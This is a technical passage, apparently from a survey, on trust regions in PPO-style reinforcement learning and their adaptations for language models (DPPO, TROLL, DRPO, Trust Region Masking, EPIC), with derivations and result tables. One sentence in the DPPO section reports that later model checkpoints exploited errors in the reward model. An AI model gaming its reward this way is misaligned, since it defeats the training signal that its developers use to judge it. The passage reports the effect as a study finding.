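| Advantage | Ratio | r × A | Clipped ratio × A | Minimum | Effect on the action's probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.2 | None |
| +1 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.7 | Pushes it up |
| −1 | 0.7 | −0.7 | −0.8 | −0.8 | None |
| −1 | 1.3 | −1.3 | −1.2 | −1.3 | Pushes it down |

In the first and third rows, the update has already moved the probability in the right direction by more than 20%. The minimum is then a constant, so its gradient is zero and the action has no further influence. In the second and fourth rows, the probability has moved in the wrong direction, which can happen because updates for other actions change the same parameters. The gradient remains and pushes the probability back.

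The minimum is essential for this. If PPO used only the clipped term, a good action whose ratio had fallen to 0.7 would have zero gradient and stay there. Wang, He and colleagues (2019) tested that version in *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization*, and it failed on every task.

Clipping works well on the two-token example. At the old policy, the surrogate's slope with respect to the probability of A is +0.40. Once the probability passes 0.48, the ratio for A exceeds 1.2, and the clip removes the upward gradient from every A with a positive advantage, which lowers the slope to −0.08. An optimiser that moves in small steps therefore stops at 0.48, where the expected reward is 0.4992 and the maximum possible is 0.5. Without the clip, it would continue to 1, where the expected reward is zero.

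The clipped objective is a lower bound on the unclipped surrogate, which is what Schulman and colleagues mean when they call it a pessimistic bound in the PPO paper, but it isn't a lower bound on true performance. At 0.48 it predicts a gain of 0.032, while the true gain is 0.019. *Modern Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) makes the same point more generally and concludes that the usual form of PPO loses the improvement guarantee.

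### Why PPO became the standard

PPO needs no Fisher matrix, conjugate gradients or line search, and a developer can add it to an ordinary policy-gradient program by changing a few lines. Unlike TRPO, it also works with dropout, which switches off parts of a network at random during training, and with networks that share parameters between the policy and the value estimate. *Simple Policy Optimization* (2024) calls TRPO highly inefficient and hard to apply to large problems. This seems to conflict with the 2015 estimate that a TRPO step takes little more computation than a gradient, but that estimate relies on subsampling and custom code. TRPO also makes only one step per batch, while PPO goes through each batch several times in small pieces.

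PPO also did well in its first tests. Schulman and colleagues compared ways of restraining the update on seven simulated robots, with three runs on each. They scaled the scores so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1:

| Restraint | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | −0.39 |
| Clip, ε = 0.1 | 0.76 |
| Clip, ε = 0.2 | 0.82 |
| Clip, ε = 0.3 | 0.70 |
| KL penalty, adaptive coefficient | 0.68 to 0.74 |
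| KL penalty, fixed coefficient | 0.62 to 0.72 |

The adaptive version doubles the penalty coefficient when an update moves the policy more than 1.5 times the target distance, and halves it when the update moves the policy less than the target distance divided by 1.5. The results in the table clearly support restraining updates in some way, although the unrestrained score was negative because of a single robot, the half-cheetah. The evidence for clipping over a KL penalty is weaker, since the scores for their best settings differ by 0.08, with 21 runs each.

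In a comparison on 49 Atari games, PPO usually learned faster than ACER, a more complicated method that reuses old data, and a plain policy-gradient method. PPO had the highest average reward over all of training in 30 games, compared with 18 for ACER and 1 for the plain method. Over the last 100 episodes, however, ACER had the highest average in 28 games and PPO in 19.

### What the clip leaves unlimited

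Clipping removes an incentive to move further but does not prevent the move. The policy can still end up far from the old one in three ways.

The clip has no effect on the first gradient of each batch, so it cannot prevent a single large step. Engstrom and colleagues point out that the steepness of the surrogate determines the size of this step, which can therefore take the policy arbitrarily far from the old one. In the two-token example, a first step that raised θ by 1 would increase the probability of A from 0.40 to 0.64 and reduce the expected reward from 0.48 to 0.46.

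*Revisiting Design Choices in Proximal Policy Optimization* (Hsu, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt, 2020) describes a small task that triggers this failure. The policy picks a number, and only numbers between −1.0 and −0.8 earn a meaningful reward. PPO finds this interval within a few updates and narrows its choices around it. The narrower the policy becomes, the more strongly it reacts to an unusual sample. After about ten updates it leaves the interval, receives only random noise as reward, and doesn't return.

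The policy can also drift because actions share parameters. Suppose raising one parameter makes a good token more probable after two different prompts, and the token's probability starts at 0.5 after the first prompt and 0.9 after the second. The clip stops training on the first prompt from raising the parameter further once the token's probability there reaches 0.6. After the second prompt, the ratio can never exceed 1/0.9 = 1.11, so the clip never applies and training on that prompt keeps raising the parameter. If the parameter rises by 2 in total, the token's probability after the first prompt reaches 0.88, a ratio of 1.76.

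Wang and colleagues prove a general version of this. If the gradient of the whole batch points in a direction that raises an already excessive ratio, a small enough step will raise it further. This condition held for 25% to 45% of the samples in their benchmark tasks, depending on the task, in a set of more than a million. Momentum can have the same effect, because the optimiser keeps moving in the direction of earlier gradients.

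Finally, the clip only applies to actions in the data. Take a state with three actions and old probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, where the batch contains only the first action. An update to 0.5, 0.499 and 0.001 leaves the first action's ratio at 1, but the KL divergence from the old policy is 0.91. As the third probability approaches zero, the divergence grows without limit, even though every ratio in the batch stays within the clip range.

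Wang and colleagues ran PPO with a clip range of 0.2 and found maximum probability ratios above 4 on all their tasks. On three of the tasks, over 30% of ratios were outside the range at the end of an update. Engstrom and colleagues also found that PPO's largest ratios consistently exceeded the limit, but the average KL divergence in their well-tuned runs stayed small, comparable to TRPO's. PPO can therefore keep the policy in a trust region on average, but this depends on the optimiser as well as the objective. For this reason, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* advises developers to monitor the approximate KL divergence even when they use clipping.

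### How much of PPO's success is due to clipping

If the clip doesn't enforce a trust region, PPO's good results might have another cause. Engstrom and colleagues looked for one in the code and found that the standard PPO program included nine features that the PPO paper barely mentioned or left out, and that the TRPO baseline lacked. For example, the program rescaled rewards, normalised the robot's observations, lowered the learning rate over time and initialised the network in a special way.

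They trained both algorithms with and without these features, using at least 80 agents for each estimate:

| Algorithm | Walker | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with the extra features | 3,292 | 2,513 | 806 |
| PPO without them | 2,735 | 2,142 | 674 |
| TRPO with the extra features | 3,050 | 2,466 | 1,030 |
| TRPO without them | 2,791 | 2,043 | 586 |

The features usually mattered more than the choice of algorithm. On the hopper, they added 371 points to PPO and 423 to TRPO, while switching between the algorithms changed the score by at most 99. Engstrom and colleagues conclude that the algorithm has no significant effect once the features are held fixed. That conclusion does not hold for the humanoid, where TRPO beat PPO by 224 points when both had the features, well outside the margin of error.

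Such details mattered in other studies too. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes Andrychowicz and colleagues' experiment with 250,000 agents, in which observation normalisation, initialisation and a falling learning rate explained most of the variation. It also cites a list of 37 details needed to reproduce PPO's Atari results.

Engstrom and colleagues then removed the clip. Without it, PPO scored 2,867 on the walker, 2,371 on the hopper and 831 on the humanoid. Full PPO scored 425 points higher on the walker, and the confidence intervals don't overlap, so the survey's description of the two versions as indistinguishable is fair only for the hopper and the humanoid.

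Wang and colleagues got the opposite result. When they removed the clip, or widened its range to 0.6, training fluctuated wildly and failed on all tasks. They conclude that the clip is necessary even though it doesn't strictly bound anything. The score of −0.39 in the original PPO paper is consistent with this conclusion.

Learning rates probably explain much of the disagreement. Engstrom and colleagues tuned each version separately, and their search gave the unclipped version learning rates 5 to 7.5 times lower than full PPO's. In the original PPO experiment, the unclipped version used the same learning rate as the others. If so, a developer can limit the policy's movement with either a clip or smaller steps, and the clip makes larger steps usable. No experiment here isolates the effect of the learning rate, because Engstrom and colleagues also searched over the other features for the unclipped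 version.

If limiting the distance between policies is what matters, methods that limit it more strictly than PPO should do better. Wang and colleagues tried two changes to PPO. The first, rollback, reverses the slope of the objective outside the permitted range, so the gradient pushes an excessive ratio back instead of falling to zero. The second uses the KL divergence instead of the ratio to detect when the policy has moved too far. Truly PPO combines the two changes by adding a KL penalty only in states where the divergence exceeds a limit and the update has raised the surrogate term.

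With ten runs per task, Truly PPO's average reward was 25% higher than PPO's on the walker (4,085 against 3,276) and 15% higher on the hopper. It reached a reward of 3,000 on the walker after 244,000 simulation steps, compared with 454,000 for PPO. The benefit was small on some other tasks, and Truly PPO did slightly worse on the swimmer. Wang and colleagues prove that the method never reduces performance, but the proof uses the largest KL divergence in any state and the huge coefficient from Theorem 1, neither of which appears in the practical version. Rollback on the ratio also adds a setting that needs tuning. *Proximal Policy Optimization Smoothed Algorithm* (2020) notes that the setting's best value ranges from 0.02 to 0.3 across tasks and that results depend heavily on it.

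Hsu and colleagues found a case where the difference is larger. Their task has 100 actions, of which one earns an average reward of 1, about half earn 0.5 and the rest earn nothing. PPO with clipping got stuck on the mediocre actions in about half of the runs. If a batch doesn't contain the best action, PPO raises the probability of the mediocre ones, so the next batch is less likely to contain the best one. Cutting the learning rate to a hundredth of its original value reduced the failure rate to 15%. With a KL penalty instead of the clip, all 20 runs succeeded.

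### An improvement guarantee for clipping

The main theoretical defence of PPO doesn't rely on distance at all. Kuba, Schroeder de Witt and Foerster (2022), in *Mirror Learning*, start from a general penalty that they call a drift. A drift is never negative, equals zero at the old policy and has zero slope there. They show that PPO's objective is the ordinary surrogate minus the drift

average of max( 0, (r − clip(r)) × A ).

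For an action with an advantage of +1 and a ratio of 1.3, the drift is 1.3 − 1.2 = 0.1, and subtracting it from 1.3 gives the clipped value of 1.2. The drift is zero if the ratio is still within the range or has moved in the wrong direction.

Their theorem covers any update that exactly maximises the surrogate minus a drift term. No such update makes the policy worse, and repeated updates converge to the best possible policy. The drift term can be KL divergence, PPO's clipping term or many other functions. The theorem also covers TRPO, which has no drift term but limits the average KL divergence.

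The proof holds however often the new policy visits each state. In any state, keeping the old action probabilities gives an expected advantage of zero and a drift of zero. If the action probabilities can be chosen separately in each state, maximising expected advantage minus drift therefore gives a result of at least zero in every state. Drift is never negative, so the expected advantage is also at least zero in every state, and by the performance-difference identity the update can't reduce performance.

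Neural networks don't meet this condition, because they share parameters between states. The two-token policy doesn't meet it either, since at the clipped optimum of 0.48 the expected advantage after an A is 0.48 × (−0.60) + 0.52 × 0.40 = −0.08. The update still improves the policy, but not for the reason given in the proof.

A drift of zero also satisfies the definition, so the theorem gives the same guarantee to a method with no restraint, which picks the best action in every state. The theorem therefore can't explain why PPO works in practice when the same program without the clip scores −0.39. Kuba and colleagues present the inclusion of zero drift as a strength, because it means the framework covers classical policy iteration. Their experiments use three toy problems with one run each, and the choice of drift made little difference in them.

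Kuba and colleagues offer one explanation that we can check against data. They say PPO's adaptive KL penalty failed in practice because sudden changes in its coefficient break the definition of a drift, which a fixed coefficient satisfies. If so, the fixed penalty should have done better, but in the original PPO experiments it scored up to 0.72 and the adaptive penalty up to 0.74.

*Discovered Policy Optimisation* (2022) adds a limit that applies to real training runs. If PPO makes N gradient steps with learning rate α and caps each gradient's length at c, the parameters can't move further than N × α × c. With 320 steps, a learning rate of 0.0003 and a cap of 0.5, the limit is 0.048. The formula assumes plain gradient steps, but most PPO programs use an optimiser that rescales them. It also limits how far the parameters move rather than how much the policy's behaviour changes.

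In *Beyond the Boundaries of Proximal Policy Optimization*, Tan, Toledo and colleagues (2024) accept both that clipping defines no formal trust region and that mirror learning gives it a theoretical motivation. They also tested whether PPO's updates are the right size. Their method runs a normal PPO update, then multiplies the total parameter change by a constant before collecting new data, so a constant of 1 gives standard PPO. Compared with a baseline that had 600 tuning trials per task, a tuned constant improved results by 5% to 10% on two of three groups of tasks and made no difference on the third. So even with a well-chosen clip range, PPO's update isn't always the best size.

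### Limiting the advantage-weighted ratio instead

TRPO and PPO limit changes in an action's probability without regard to the size of its advantage. *Trust-Region-Free Policy Optimization for Stochastic Policies* (Sun, Ellis and colleagues, 2023) proposes limiting the product (r − 1) × A instead of the distance between policies. Under this rule, the larger an action's advantage, the less its probability can change.

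Their algorithm, TREFree, maximises the average of

min( (r − 1) × A, 0.01 ).

An action with an advantage of 1 loses its gradient once its ratio reaches 1.01. The threshold is 1.2 for an advantage of 0.05, the same as PPO's, and 2 for an advantage of 0.01. As in PPO, taking the minimum keeps the gradient when the probability has moved in the wrong direction.

Sun and colleagues say that this preserves the guarantee of improvement. If w is the largest size of (r − 1) × A over all states and actions, and A is the old policy's exact advantage, their bound is

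J(π) − J(μ) ≥ predicted gain − 2γw / (1 − γ).

The bound is valid, but it can't certify an improvement at the discount factors normally used. The predicted gain is a sum of terms no larger than w, with weights that add up to 1/(1 − γ), so it can't exceed w/(1 − γ). The penalty is 2γ times that maximum, which is larger whenever γ is above 0.5. With γ = 0.99 and w = 0.01, the predicted gain is at most 1 and the penalty is 1.98. Smaller steps don't help, because the gain and the penalty shrink in proportion. The penalty in Theorem 1 shrinks faster, with the square of the distance.

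TREFree also has PPO's weakness, because the cap removes an incentive but doesn't stop other samples from pushing the product past 0.01. The case for using it is therefore experimental. TREFree beat both TRPO and PPO on five of six simulated robot tasks, including the humanoid, and lost to both on the hopper. Sun and colleagues tuned PPO's clip range but left TRPO at its default settings, so the comparison with PPO is fairer.

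In the same study, PPO's importance ratios grew without bound during training, while those of TRPO and TREFree stayed within a limited range. TRPO's ratios moved both above and below 1, but TREFree's mostly stayed above 1, so its updates mainly raised the probability of actions in the data.

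## Trust regions for language models: large vocabularies and long responses

In PPO's first tests, on robots and games, an agent controlled only a few motors or buttons. Language models choose from vocabularies with far more options, which makes the importance ratio a poor measure of how far the policy has moved. They also write long responses, which makes the improvement bound too weak to use.

### One ratio as an estimate of distance

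PPO's clip depends only on the ratio r of the token that the model happened to sample. Qi and colleagues relate this ratio to total variation:

TV(μ, π) = ½ × average of |r − 1|,

where the average is over tokens drawn from the behaviour policy μ. In the earlier three-token example, the probabilities change from (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) to (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), so the ratios are 1.2, 1 and 0.5. The average of |r − 1| is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.2, and half of that is the total variation of 0.1. PPO uses only one of the three ratios, so its estimate is 0.1, 0 or 0.25, depending on the token drawn.

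The estimate gets much worse when some tokens are very rare. Qi and colleagues compare two changes, shown here with a clip range of 0.2:

| Token | Old probability | New probability | Ratio | Probability moved | Does the clip stop the change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 100 | 0.0099 | Yes |
| Common | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.19 | No |

The second change moves 19 times as much probability as the first, but only the first triggers the clip. If the clip held exactly, a token with a probability of 0.0001 could rise by only 20% per batch and would need 47 batches to reach 0.5.

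Rare tokens come up often enough for this to matter. Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that 7.8% of the tokens sampled from a 30-billion-parameter model had a probability of 1% or less (*Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL*). Qi and colleagues show that the training-inference mismatch alone makes the ratios of such tokens fluctuate widely, so rounding errors can trigger clipping.

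To measure the effect of clipping unlikely tokens, Qi and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model with GRPO and switched off the clip for tokens with a probability below 0.1 under the behaviour policy. The model learned substantially faster than in the unmodified run, where most of the clipped tokens had probabilities below 0.15.

They also removed the upper and lower clipping limits separately for these rare tokens. Removing only the upper limit, which lets the probabilities of good rare tokens rise freely, barely sped up learning. Removing only the lower limit made early learning much faster, but performance later dropped as the model's choices became too similar. Removing both limits worked best.

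Qi and colleagues also list the tokens that GRPO clipped most often. These include numbers, mathematical symbols and words such as "Wait", "Thus" and "Since", so they argue that clipping interferes with reasoning. The lists are weaker evidence than the training runs, because they also contain "the", "of" and the comma. Such lists will contain many common tokens unless the counts are adjusted for how often each token appears in the text.

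### Masking by divergence

Qi and colleagues' remedy, DPPO (divergence proximal policy optimisation), keeps the structure of PPO but replaces the test of distance. It multiplies each token's term r × A by a mask, which is 0 if

- the divergence D between μ and π in that state exceeds a threshold δ, and
- the update would move the token's ratio further from 1, meaning that A is positive and r is above 1, or A is negative and r is below 1.

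Otherwise the mask is 1. With |r − 1| in place of D, this is PPO's clip.

Computing D over the whole vocabulary for every token would take too much memory, so Qi and colleagues offer two approximations. The binary version groups together all tokens except the sampled one. Its total variation is |μ(a) − π(a)|, the change in the sampled token's probability. The top-K version keeps the 20 most probable tokens and the sampled one separate, and groups the rest. Both approximations can underestimate the true divergence but never overestimate it.

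Like PPO, the binary version can miss changes in the probabilities of tokens that the model didn't sample. In the earlier example of a change from (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) to (0.5, 0.499, 0.001), the binary divergence for the first token is zero, although the true total variation is 0.199. The top-K version would detect this change. In one of Qi and colleagues' runs, the 20 most probable tokens held 99.4% of the probability at the start and 99.9% after 100 steps, so the top-K version misses very little. Yet training with it went no better than with the binary version in their comparison, which suggests that the changes the binary version misses rarely matter in practice.

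The main tests were five large training runs on about 13,000 mathematics problems. Four used a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion parameters, which sends each token through only a few of its sub-networks, and the fifth used an ordinary 8-billion-parameter model. The baselines were GRPO, which clipped the ratio to between 0.8 and 1.27, and CISPO, which caps the ratio but has no mask. DPPO learned faster than GRPO and ended with higher scores in all five settings. GRPO collapsed in one of them and CISPO in another.

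DPPO also beat baselines that used routing replay. This technique records which sub-networks processed each token during generation and forces the training software to use the same ones. Adding routing replay to DPPO improved the results further.

The thresholds in these runs cast doubt on Qi and colleagues' claim that PPO restrains common tokens too little, though not on their claim that it restrains rare tokens too much. The total-variation version of DPPO used δ = 0.2 in four of the five runs, and at that setting it is almost never stricter than PPO's clip. The clip lets a token with probability p fall by at most 0.2p, which is always less than the 0.2 that DPPO allows. For increases, DPPO is stricter only when p is between about 0.74 and 0.80. DPPO allows even the fall from 0.99 to 0.80, because the change is only 0.19.

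This version's advantage in those four runs therefore probably comes from looser limits on rare tokens. The KL version, with a threshold of 0.05, restrains common tokens more. It would stop a token's probability falling from 0.99 at about 0.92, but would still allow the rise from 0.0001 to 0.01. Both versions did well, and their results changed little across total-variation thresholds from 0.10 to 0.20 and KL thresholds from 0.05 to 0.15.

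DPPO also helped when the reward came from a learned model. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter chat model and tested it on AlpacaEval 2.0, which measures how often a judge prefers the model's answers to those of a reference model. After 150 steps, the length-adjusted win rate was 80.9% with DPPO and 77.1% with GRPO, up from 59.4% before training. Later versions of the model earned higher rewards but lower win rates, because they had learned to exploit errors in the reward model. A trust region doesn't prevent this, because it limits only the size of each step.

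### Updates that have already gone too far

DPPO's mask keeps a token's full gradient inside the trust region and sets it to zero as soon as the token crosses the threshold, so the token's own gradient can't push it back. Three methods change this behaviour.

**TROLL.** Becker, Freymuth and colleagues (2025), in *TROLL*, replace the clip with a projection. If the new distribution for a token is too far from the old one, TROLL finds the distribution closest to the new one that satisfies

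KL(projected ‖ old) ≤ ε.

The solution is a weighted average of the old and new log-probabilities, rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose a token's probability rises from 0.5 to 0.9 in a two-token vocabulary and the KL limit is 0.05. The new distribution's KL divergence from the old one is 0.37, so the projection lowers the token's probability to 0.66. The projection is differentiable, so the token still contributes a gradient.

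The Qwen3 models have a vocabulary of 151,936 tokens, so TROLL keeps only the most probable ones, up to 64. Usually 5 to 10 tokens hold 99.999% of the probability.

TROLL enforces the trust region exactly in the training objective by projecting the probabilities used there. The model's own output can still leave the region, so TROLL adds a penalty that pulls that output towards the projected distribution. The penalty encourages the policy that generates the next batch to stay within the trust region but doesn't guarantee it.

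Becker and colleagues compared TROLL with clipping in five algorithms that differ mainly in how they estimate advantages. These are the success rates, in percent, of a model with 8 billion parameters:

| Algorithm | Held-out training problems: clip | TROLL | Seven mathematics benchmarks: clip | TROLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 64.0 | 69.1 | 54.1 | 55.1 |
| Dr. GRPO | 65.3 | 67.4 | 54.9 | 54.6 |
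| PPO | 60.2 | 71.5 | 50.8 | 59.1 |
| GSPO | 0.0 | 70.6 | 0.0 | 58.0 |
| REINFORCE++ | 62.6 | 72.8 | 52.0 | 57.8 |

GSPO, which uses one averaged ratio for the whole response, collapsed with clipping but not with TROLL. Becker and colleagues report typical gains of 3 to 10 percentage points in mathematics and 7 to 18 in programming. On the benchmarks, however, GRPO gained only one point and Dr. GRPO lost slightly. TROLL adjusted about as many tokens as the clip did, so its results don't come from restraining more of them. Becker and colleagues tested it only on ordinary models of up to 14 billion parameters, not on mixture-of-experts models, where instability is often worse.

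**DRPO.** Yao and colleagues keep DPPO's binary measure but replace the on-off mask with a gradual weight. When an update moves a token's probability away from its old value, they multiply the gradient by

w = 1 − |π(a) − μ(a)| / δ.

When the update moves the probability back toward its old value, the minus sign becomes a plus. With δ = 0.15 and an old probability of 0.5, a good token has a weight of 0.5 when its current probability is 0.575 and a weight of zero when it is 0.65. At 0.80 the weight is −1, so the gradient reverses and pushes the probability down.

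*Simple Policy Optimization* had already used such a weight with |r − 1| as the distance. It can give a rare token a very large weight, because the token's ratio has no upper limit. DRPO's weights stay between 1 − 1/δ and 1 + 1/δ, because a probability can't change by more than 1.

Yao and colleagues tested DRPO in six settings, including two that used 8-bit arithmetic, which widens the gap between the software that generates responses and the software that trains the model. DRPO matched or beat the best other method in all six. Without a trust region, accuracy fell during training in three settings, in one case from 25% to 17%. Ratio-based methods often collapsed in the 8-bit settings.

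Most of DRPO's benefit seems to come from the reversed gradient. A variant that acted like DPPO inside the trust region and like DRPO outside it performed about as well as full DRPO. This fits the earlier results for Truly PPO, which also pushes the policy back.

Yao and colleagues give DRPO's threshold in these experiments as 12.5, but this may be 1/δ, which would make δ 0.08. If δ were 12.5, the weight would always stay between 0.92 and 1.08 and the gradient would never reverse. DRPO would then be nearly identical to training without a trust region, yet the two gave clearly different results.

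**Predictive masks.** DPPO measures the distance between policies with a divergence, but uses the sampled token's ratio to determine whether an update would move them further apart. Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Predictive Divergence Masks for LLM RL* that the two can conflict. Suppose three tokens had probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4 and now have 0.8, 0.12 and 0.08. The KL divergence is 0.39, far outside the trust region. If the model sampled the second token and its advantage is positive, DPPO blocks the update, because the token's ratio is already 1.2 and would rise further. But raising this token's probability lowers mainly that of the first token, which has grown far too much, so the update would reduce the divergence.

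Zhou and colleagues derive a formula for this effect. When a small step raises the sampled token k, the KL divergence changes in proportion to

(π_k − μ_k) + Σᵢ πᵢ(μᵢ − πᵢ).

The first term has the same sign as r − 1, so it reproduces DPPO's test of direction. The second accounts for the rest of the vocabulary. In the example, the terms are 0.02 and −0.217, so the divergence falls. The sign flips for a negative advantage. The predictive mask blocks an update only if the state is outside the trust region and the formula predicts a further increase in divergence.

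The two tests rarely disagree. Zhou and colleagues generated 1,024 responses for each of 61 random seeds. On average, 1,435 tokens per seed were outside the trust region, and the tests disagreed on about 82 of them. The divergence later increased for 34.2% of the disputed updates that the predictive test allowed and 36.9% of those that DPPO's test allowed. Both error rates are high, partly because updates for other tokens also change the same distribution. The predictive test did better on 38 of the 61 seeds, which is weak evidence of a difference.

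Even so, the predictive masks trained better than DPPO in all four model settings tested. The change affects one token in every twelve responses, so its visible effect is surprising and needs replication. The idea also requires the top-K version of DPPO, because the predictive test is identical to DPPO's under the binary KL approximation.

### Why long responses weaken the bound

All of these methods limit the change at each token, but the surrogate's error accumulates over the whole response. Qi and colleagues give an exact formula for rewards that arrive at the end of a response. If R is the reward and rₜ the ratio of token t, the surrogate predicts a gain of

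average of R × Σₜ (rₜ − 1),

and the true gain is smaller by

average of R × Σₜ (rₜ − 1) × (1 − rₜ₊₁ × rₜ₊₂ × … × r_T).

Both averages are over responses from the behaviour policy. In the earlier two-token example, raising the probability of A from 0.40 to 0.45 gives ratios of 1.125 for A and 0.917 for B. Only the responses AB and BA earn a reward, and each has a probability of 0.24. Each contributes 0.24 × 0.125 × 0.083 = 0.0025 to the error, so the total is 0.005, as found before.

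A token adds to the error only if both its own probability and the probability of what follows have changed. The error can therefore grow with the number of pairs of tokens, and a response of 4,096 tokens contains about 8.4 million pairs. The classical bound given earlier, 2T(T − 1)α², where α is the largest total variation, allows an error of 4α² for each pair.

Li and colleagues calculate what this means for a response of 4,096 tokens with a KL divergence of at most 0.0001 at every token. By Pinsker's inequality, α² is at most half the KL divergence, so the bound is

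4,096 × 4,095 × 0.0001 ≈ 1,677.

The reward is at most 1, so a bound of 1,677 is useless. At DPPO's total-variation threshold of 0.15, the same formula gives about 755,000.

### Tighter bounds

Much of this looseness comes from one step in the proof of the classical bound, which allows the distribution over partial responses to shift by up to α with every token. With a KL divergence of 0.0001, α can be as large as 0.0071, so the allowed shift reaches 29 by the end of the response. But this shift is a total variation distance, which can't exceed 1.

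Li and colleagues replace this step in several ways:

- The capped bound limits the shift to 1.
- The Pinsker-marginal bound adds up the KL divergences of the earlier tokens and converts the sum to total variation at the end. The shift then grows with the square root of the number of tokens, and the bound with T^1.5.
- The mixed bound uses the divergence between the two policies' distributions over complete responses, which limits the shift at every token. The bound grows in proportion to T if that divergence stays fixed.

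The table shows their results for 4,096 tokens. The first column of numbers assumes only that the KL divergence is at most 0.0001 per token and 0.01 for the whole response. The second also assumes that the total variation is at most 0.005 per token and 0.05 for the whole response.

| Bound | KL only | KL and total variation |
|---|---|---|
| Classical | 1,677 | 839 |
| Capped | 113.8 | 79.9 |
| Pinsker-marginal | 35.0 | 24.7 |
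| Mixed | 8.2 | 4.1 |

The smallest bound, 4.1, is about 400 times smaller than 1,677, and Li and colleagues describe their guarantees as the first non-vacuous ones for long responses. But 4.1 is still more than four times the maximum reward. The mixed total-variation bound is 4 × T × (largest total variation per token) × (total variation for the whole response). If the total variation for the whole response stays at 0.05, the bound falls below the maximum reward of 1 only when the largest total variation per token is below about 0.0012, a quarter of the assumed value.

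A trainer who can limit only the KL divergence per token needs a much stricter limit. The Pinsker-marginal bound is then the best in the table, and it falls below 1 when the limit is below about 0.0000029. The classical bound would require a limit of 0.00000006.

Even a bound just below 1 would rarely guarantee an improvement. With rewards between 0 and 1, the expected reward can't change by more than the total variation for the whole response, which is 0.05 in this example. A bound of 4.1 could guarantee an improvement only if the surrogate predicted a gain above 4.1, more than 80 times the largest possible true gain. For the mixed bound to fall below the largest possible gain, the total variation per token must be below 1/(4T), or 0.00006.

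Qi and colleagues propose another bound that grows more slowly with length. For rewards of at most 1, it is four times the expected sum of the total variations at all tokens. They consider it better suited to long responses, and it often is a better limit on the error, but it can never guarantee an improvement. When rewards lie between 0 and 1, the predicted gain can't exceed the expected sum, so subtracting four times that sum always leaves a negative number.

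Li and colleagues also derive an adaptive bound, which multiplies the average divergence at each position by a factor that accounts for the tokens still to come. The same change therefore adds more to the bound near the start of a response than near the end, and a change to the last token adds nothing. This bound is tighter when most tokens barely change, but it still depends partly on the largest divergence in any state.

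### Where the clip leaks

When a token has a negative advantage and a ratio above the clipping range, PPO keeps the gradient that pushes the token's probability back down. That gradient grows in proportion to the ratio, which has no upper limit, so clipping does not limit some very large updates.

Li and colleagues note that a large ratio can also be an artefact of the software. In a mixture-of-experts model, a tiny rounding difference can send a token through different sub-networks and change its probability greatly. They give the example of a token with a probability of 0.9 during generation and 0.001 during training, for which they report a ratio of about 900.

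The example inverts the ratio. The training probability belongs in the numerator, so the ratio is 0.001/0.9, or about 0.0011. With a negative advantage, the clip would remove this token's gradient, so there would be no leak. The leak occurs in the opposite case, when a token has a probability of 0.001 during generation and 0.9 during training. Its ratio is 900, so in a wrong response with an advantage of −0.58 its coefficient is −522, about 900 times that of an ordinary token in the same response.

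The corrected case is rarer than the printed one suggests, because the model samples such a token only once in 1,000 visits to that state. But a batch can contain millions of tokens, so some of these rare tokens will appear. DPPO's mask also allows these updates, since they move the ratio back towards 1. In their large runs, Qi and colleagues also capped the ratio at 5, which limits the harm these updates can do.

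### Discarding whole responses

Li and colleagues' method, Trust Region Masking, removes entire responses from the update:

1. Store the probabilities from generation and compute the new policy's probabilities for the same responses.
2. Calculate the KL divergence at every token.
3. If the largest value in a response exceeds a threshold, set the gradient of the whole response to zero.
4. Divide the total gradient by the original number of responses, including the discarded ones.

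The method discards the whole response because the error depends on the whole sequence. Dropping only an outlying token's gradient would leave the two policies just as far apart. A variant averages the KL divergence over the response's tokens instead of taking the largest value.

In a test on a model with 8 billion parameters, using different software for generation and training, training was less stable with PPO's clip than with unclipped importance ratios. Masking kept training stable with a limit of either 0.05 on the largest KL divergence or 0.001 on the average. Looser limits of 0.1 on the largest and 0.002 on the average failed separately but worked together, perhaps because the first catches outliers and the second catches gradual drift.

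The theoretical guarantee doesn't cover these results. For 4,096 tokens, a limit of 0.05 is about 17,000 times larger than the 0.0000029 calculated above. The guarantee also requires the limit to hold in every state the policies can reach. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the mask never discards anything when this condition holds, and that the bound doesn't apply otherwise. They therefore see masking as a way to remove destructive updates and to test whether the condition holds.

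They recommend keeping the share of accepted responses above 70%. This threshold may be useful as a warning sign, but by their own argument a single rejected response disproves the condition. They also prove a weaker guarantee that doesn't need the condition but subtracts the rejection rate from the guaranteed gain. If the mask rejects 30% of responses, an update's predicted gain would have to exceed 0.3, even before the other penalties are subtracted, to guarantee any improvement.

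The mask also rejects long responses more often, because they contain more tokens that might exceed the limit. If each token has an independent 0.01% chance of exceeding it, the mask accepts 90% of responses with 1,000 tokens, 66% of those with 4,096 and 19% of those with 16,384. This could discourage the long solutions that hard problems need. Li and colleagues suggest averaging |r − 1| over the response to reduce the bias, although this no longer directly controls the largest divergence.

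### Limits on the whole prefix

Small changes can also add up without any token exceeding a limit. If 100 consecutive tokens each have a ratio of 1.05, all are well inside PPO's range, but the new policy is 131 times as likely to write that passage as the old one. *EPIC* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines a trust region for this cumulative change. Its prefix ratio is the product of all token ratios up to and including the current one.

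The prefix ratio makes the performance-difference identity exact for data from the old policy:

J(π) − J(μ) = average of Σₜ (prefix ratio at t) × A_μ(sₜ, aₜ).

Unlike the ordinary surrogate, this also corrects the state frequencies. For the two-token example with a step to 0.45, the sum is 0.01 + 0.005 = 0.015, which is the true gain.

EPIC gives each prefix a KL budget that grows in proportion to its length t. It measures the change in a prefix by r − 1 − ln r, where r is the prefix ratio, because the average of this quantity under the old policy equals the KL divergence between the two policies' prefixes. The limit on each sampled prefix is

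(r − 1 − ln r) × p ≤ t × δ,

where p is the geometric mean of the old policy's token probabilities. EPIC solves this for the smallest and largest permitted ratios and clips there, with separate values of δ for the two sides.

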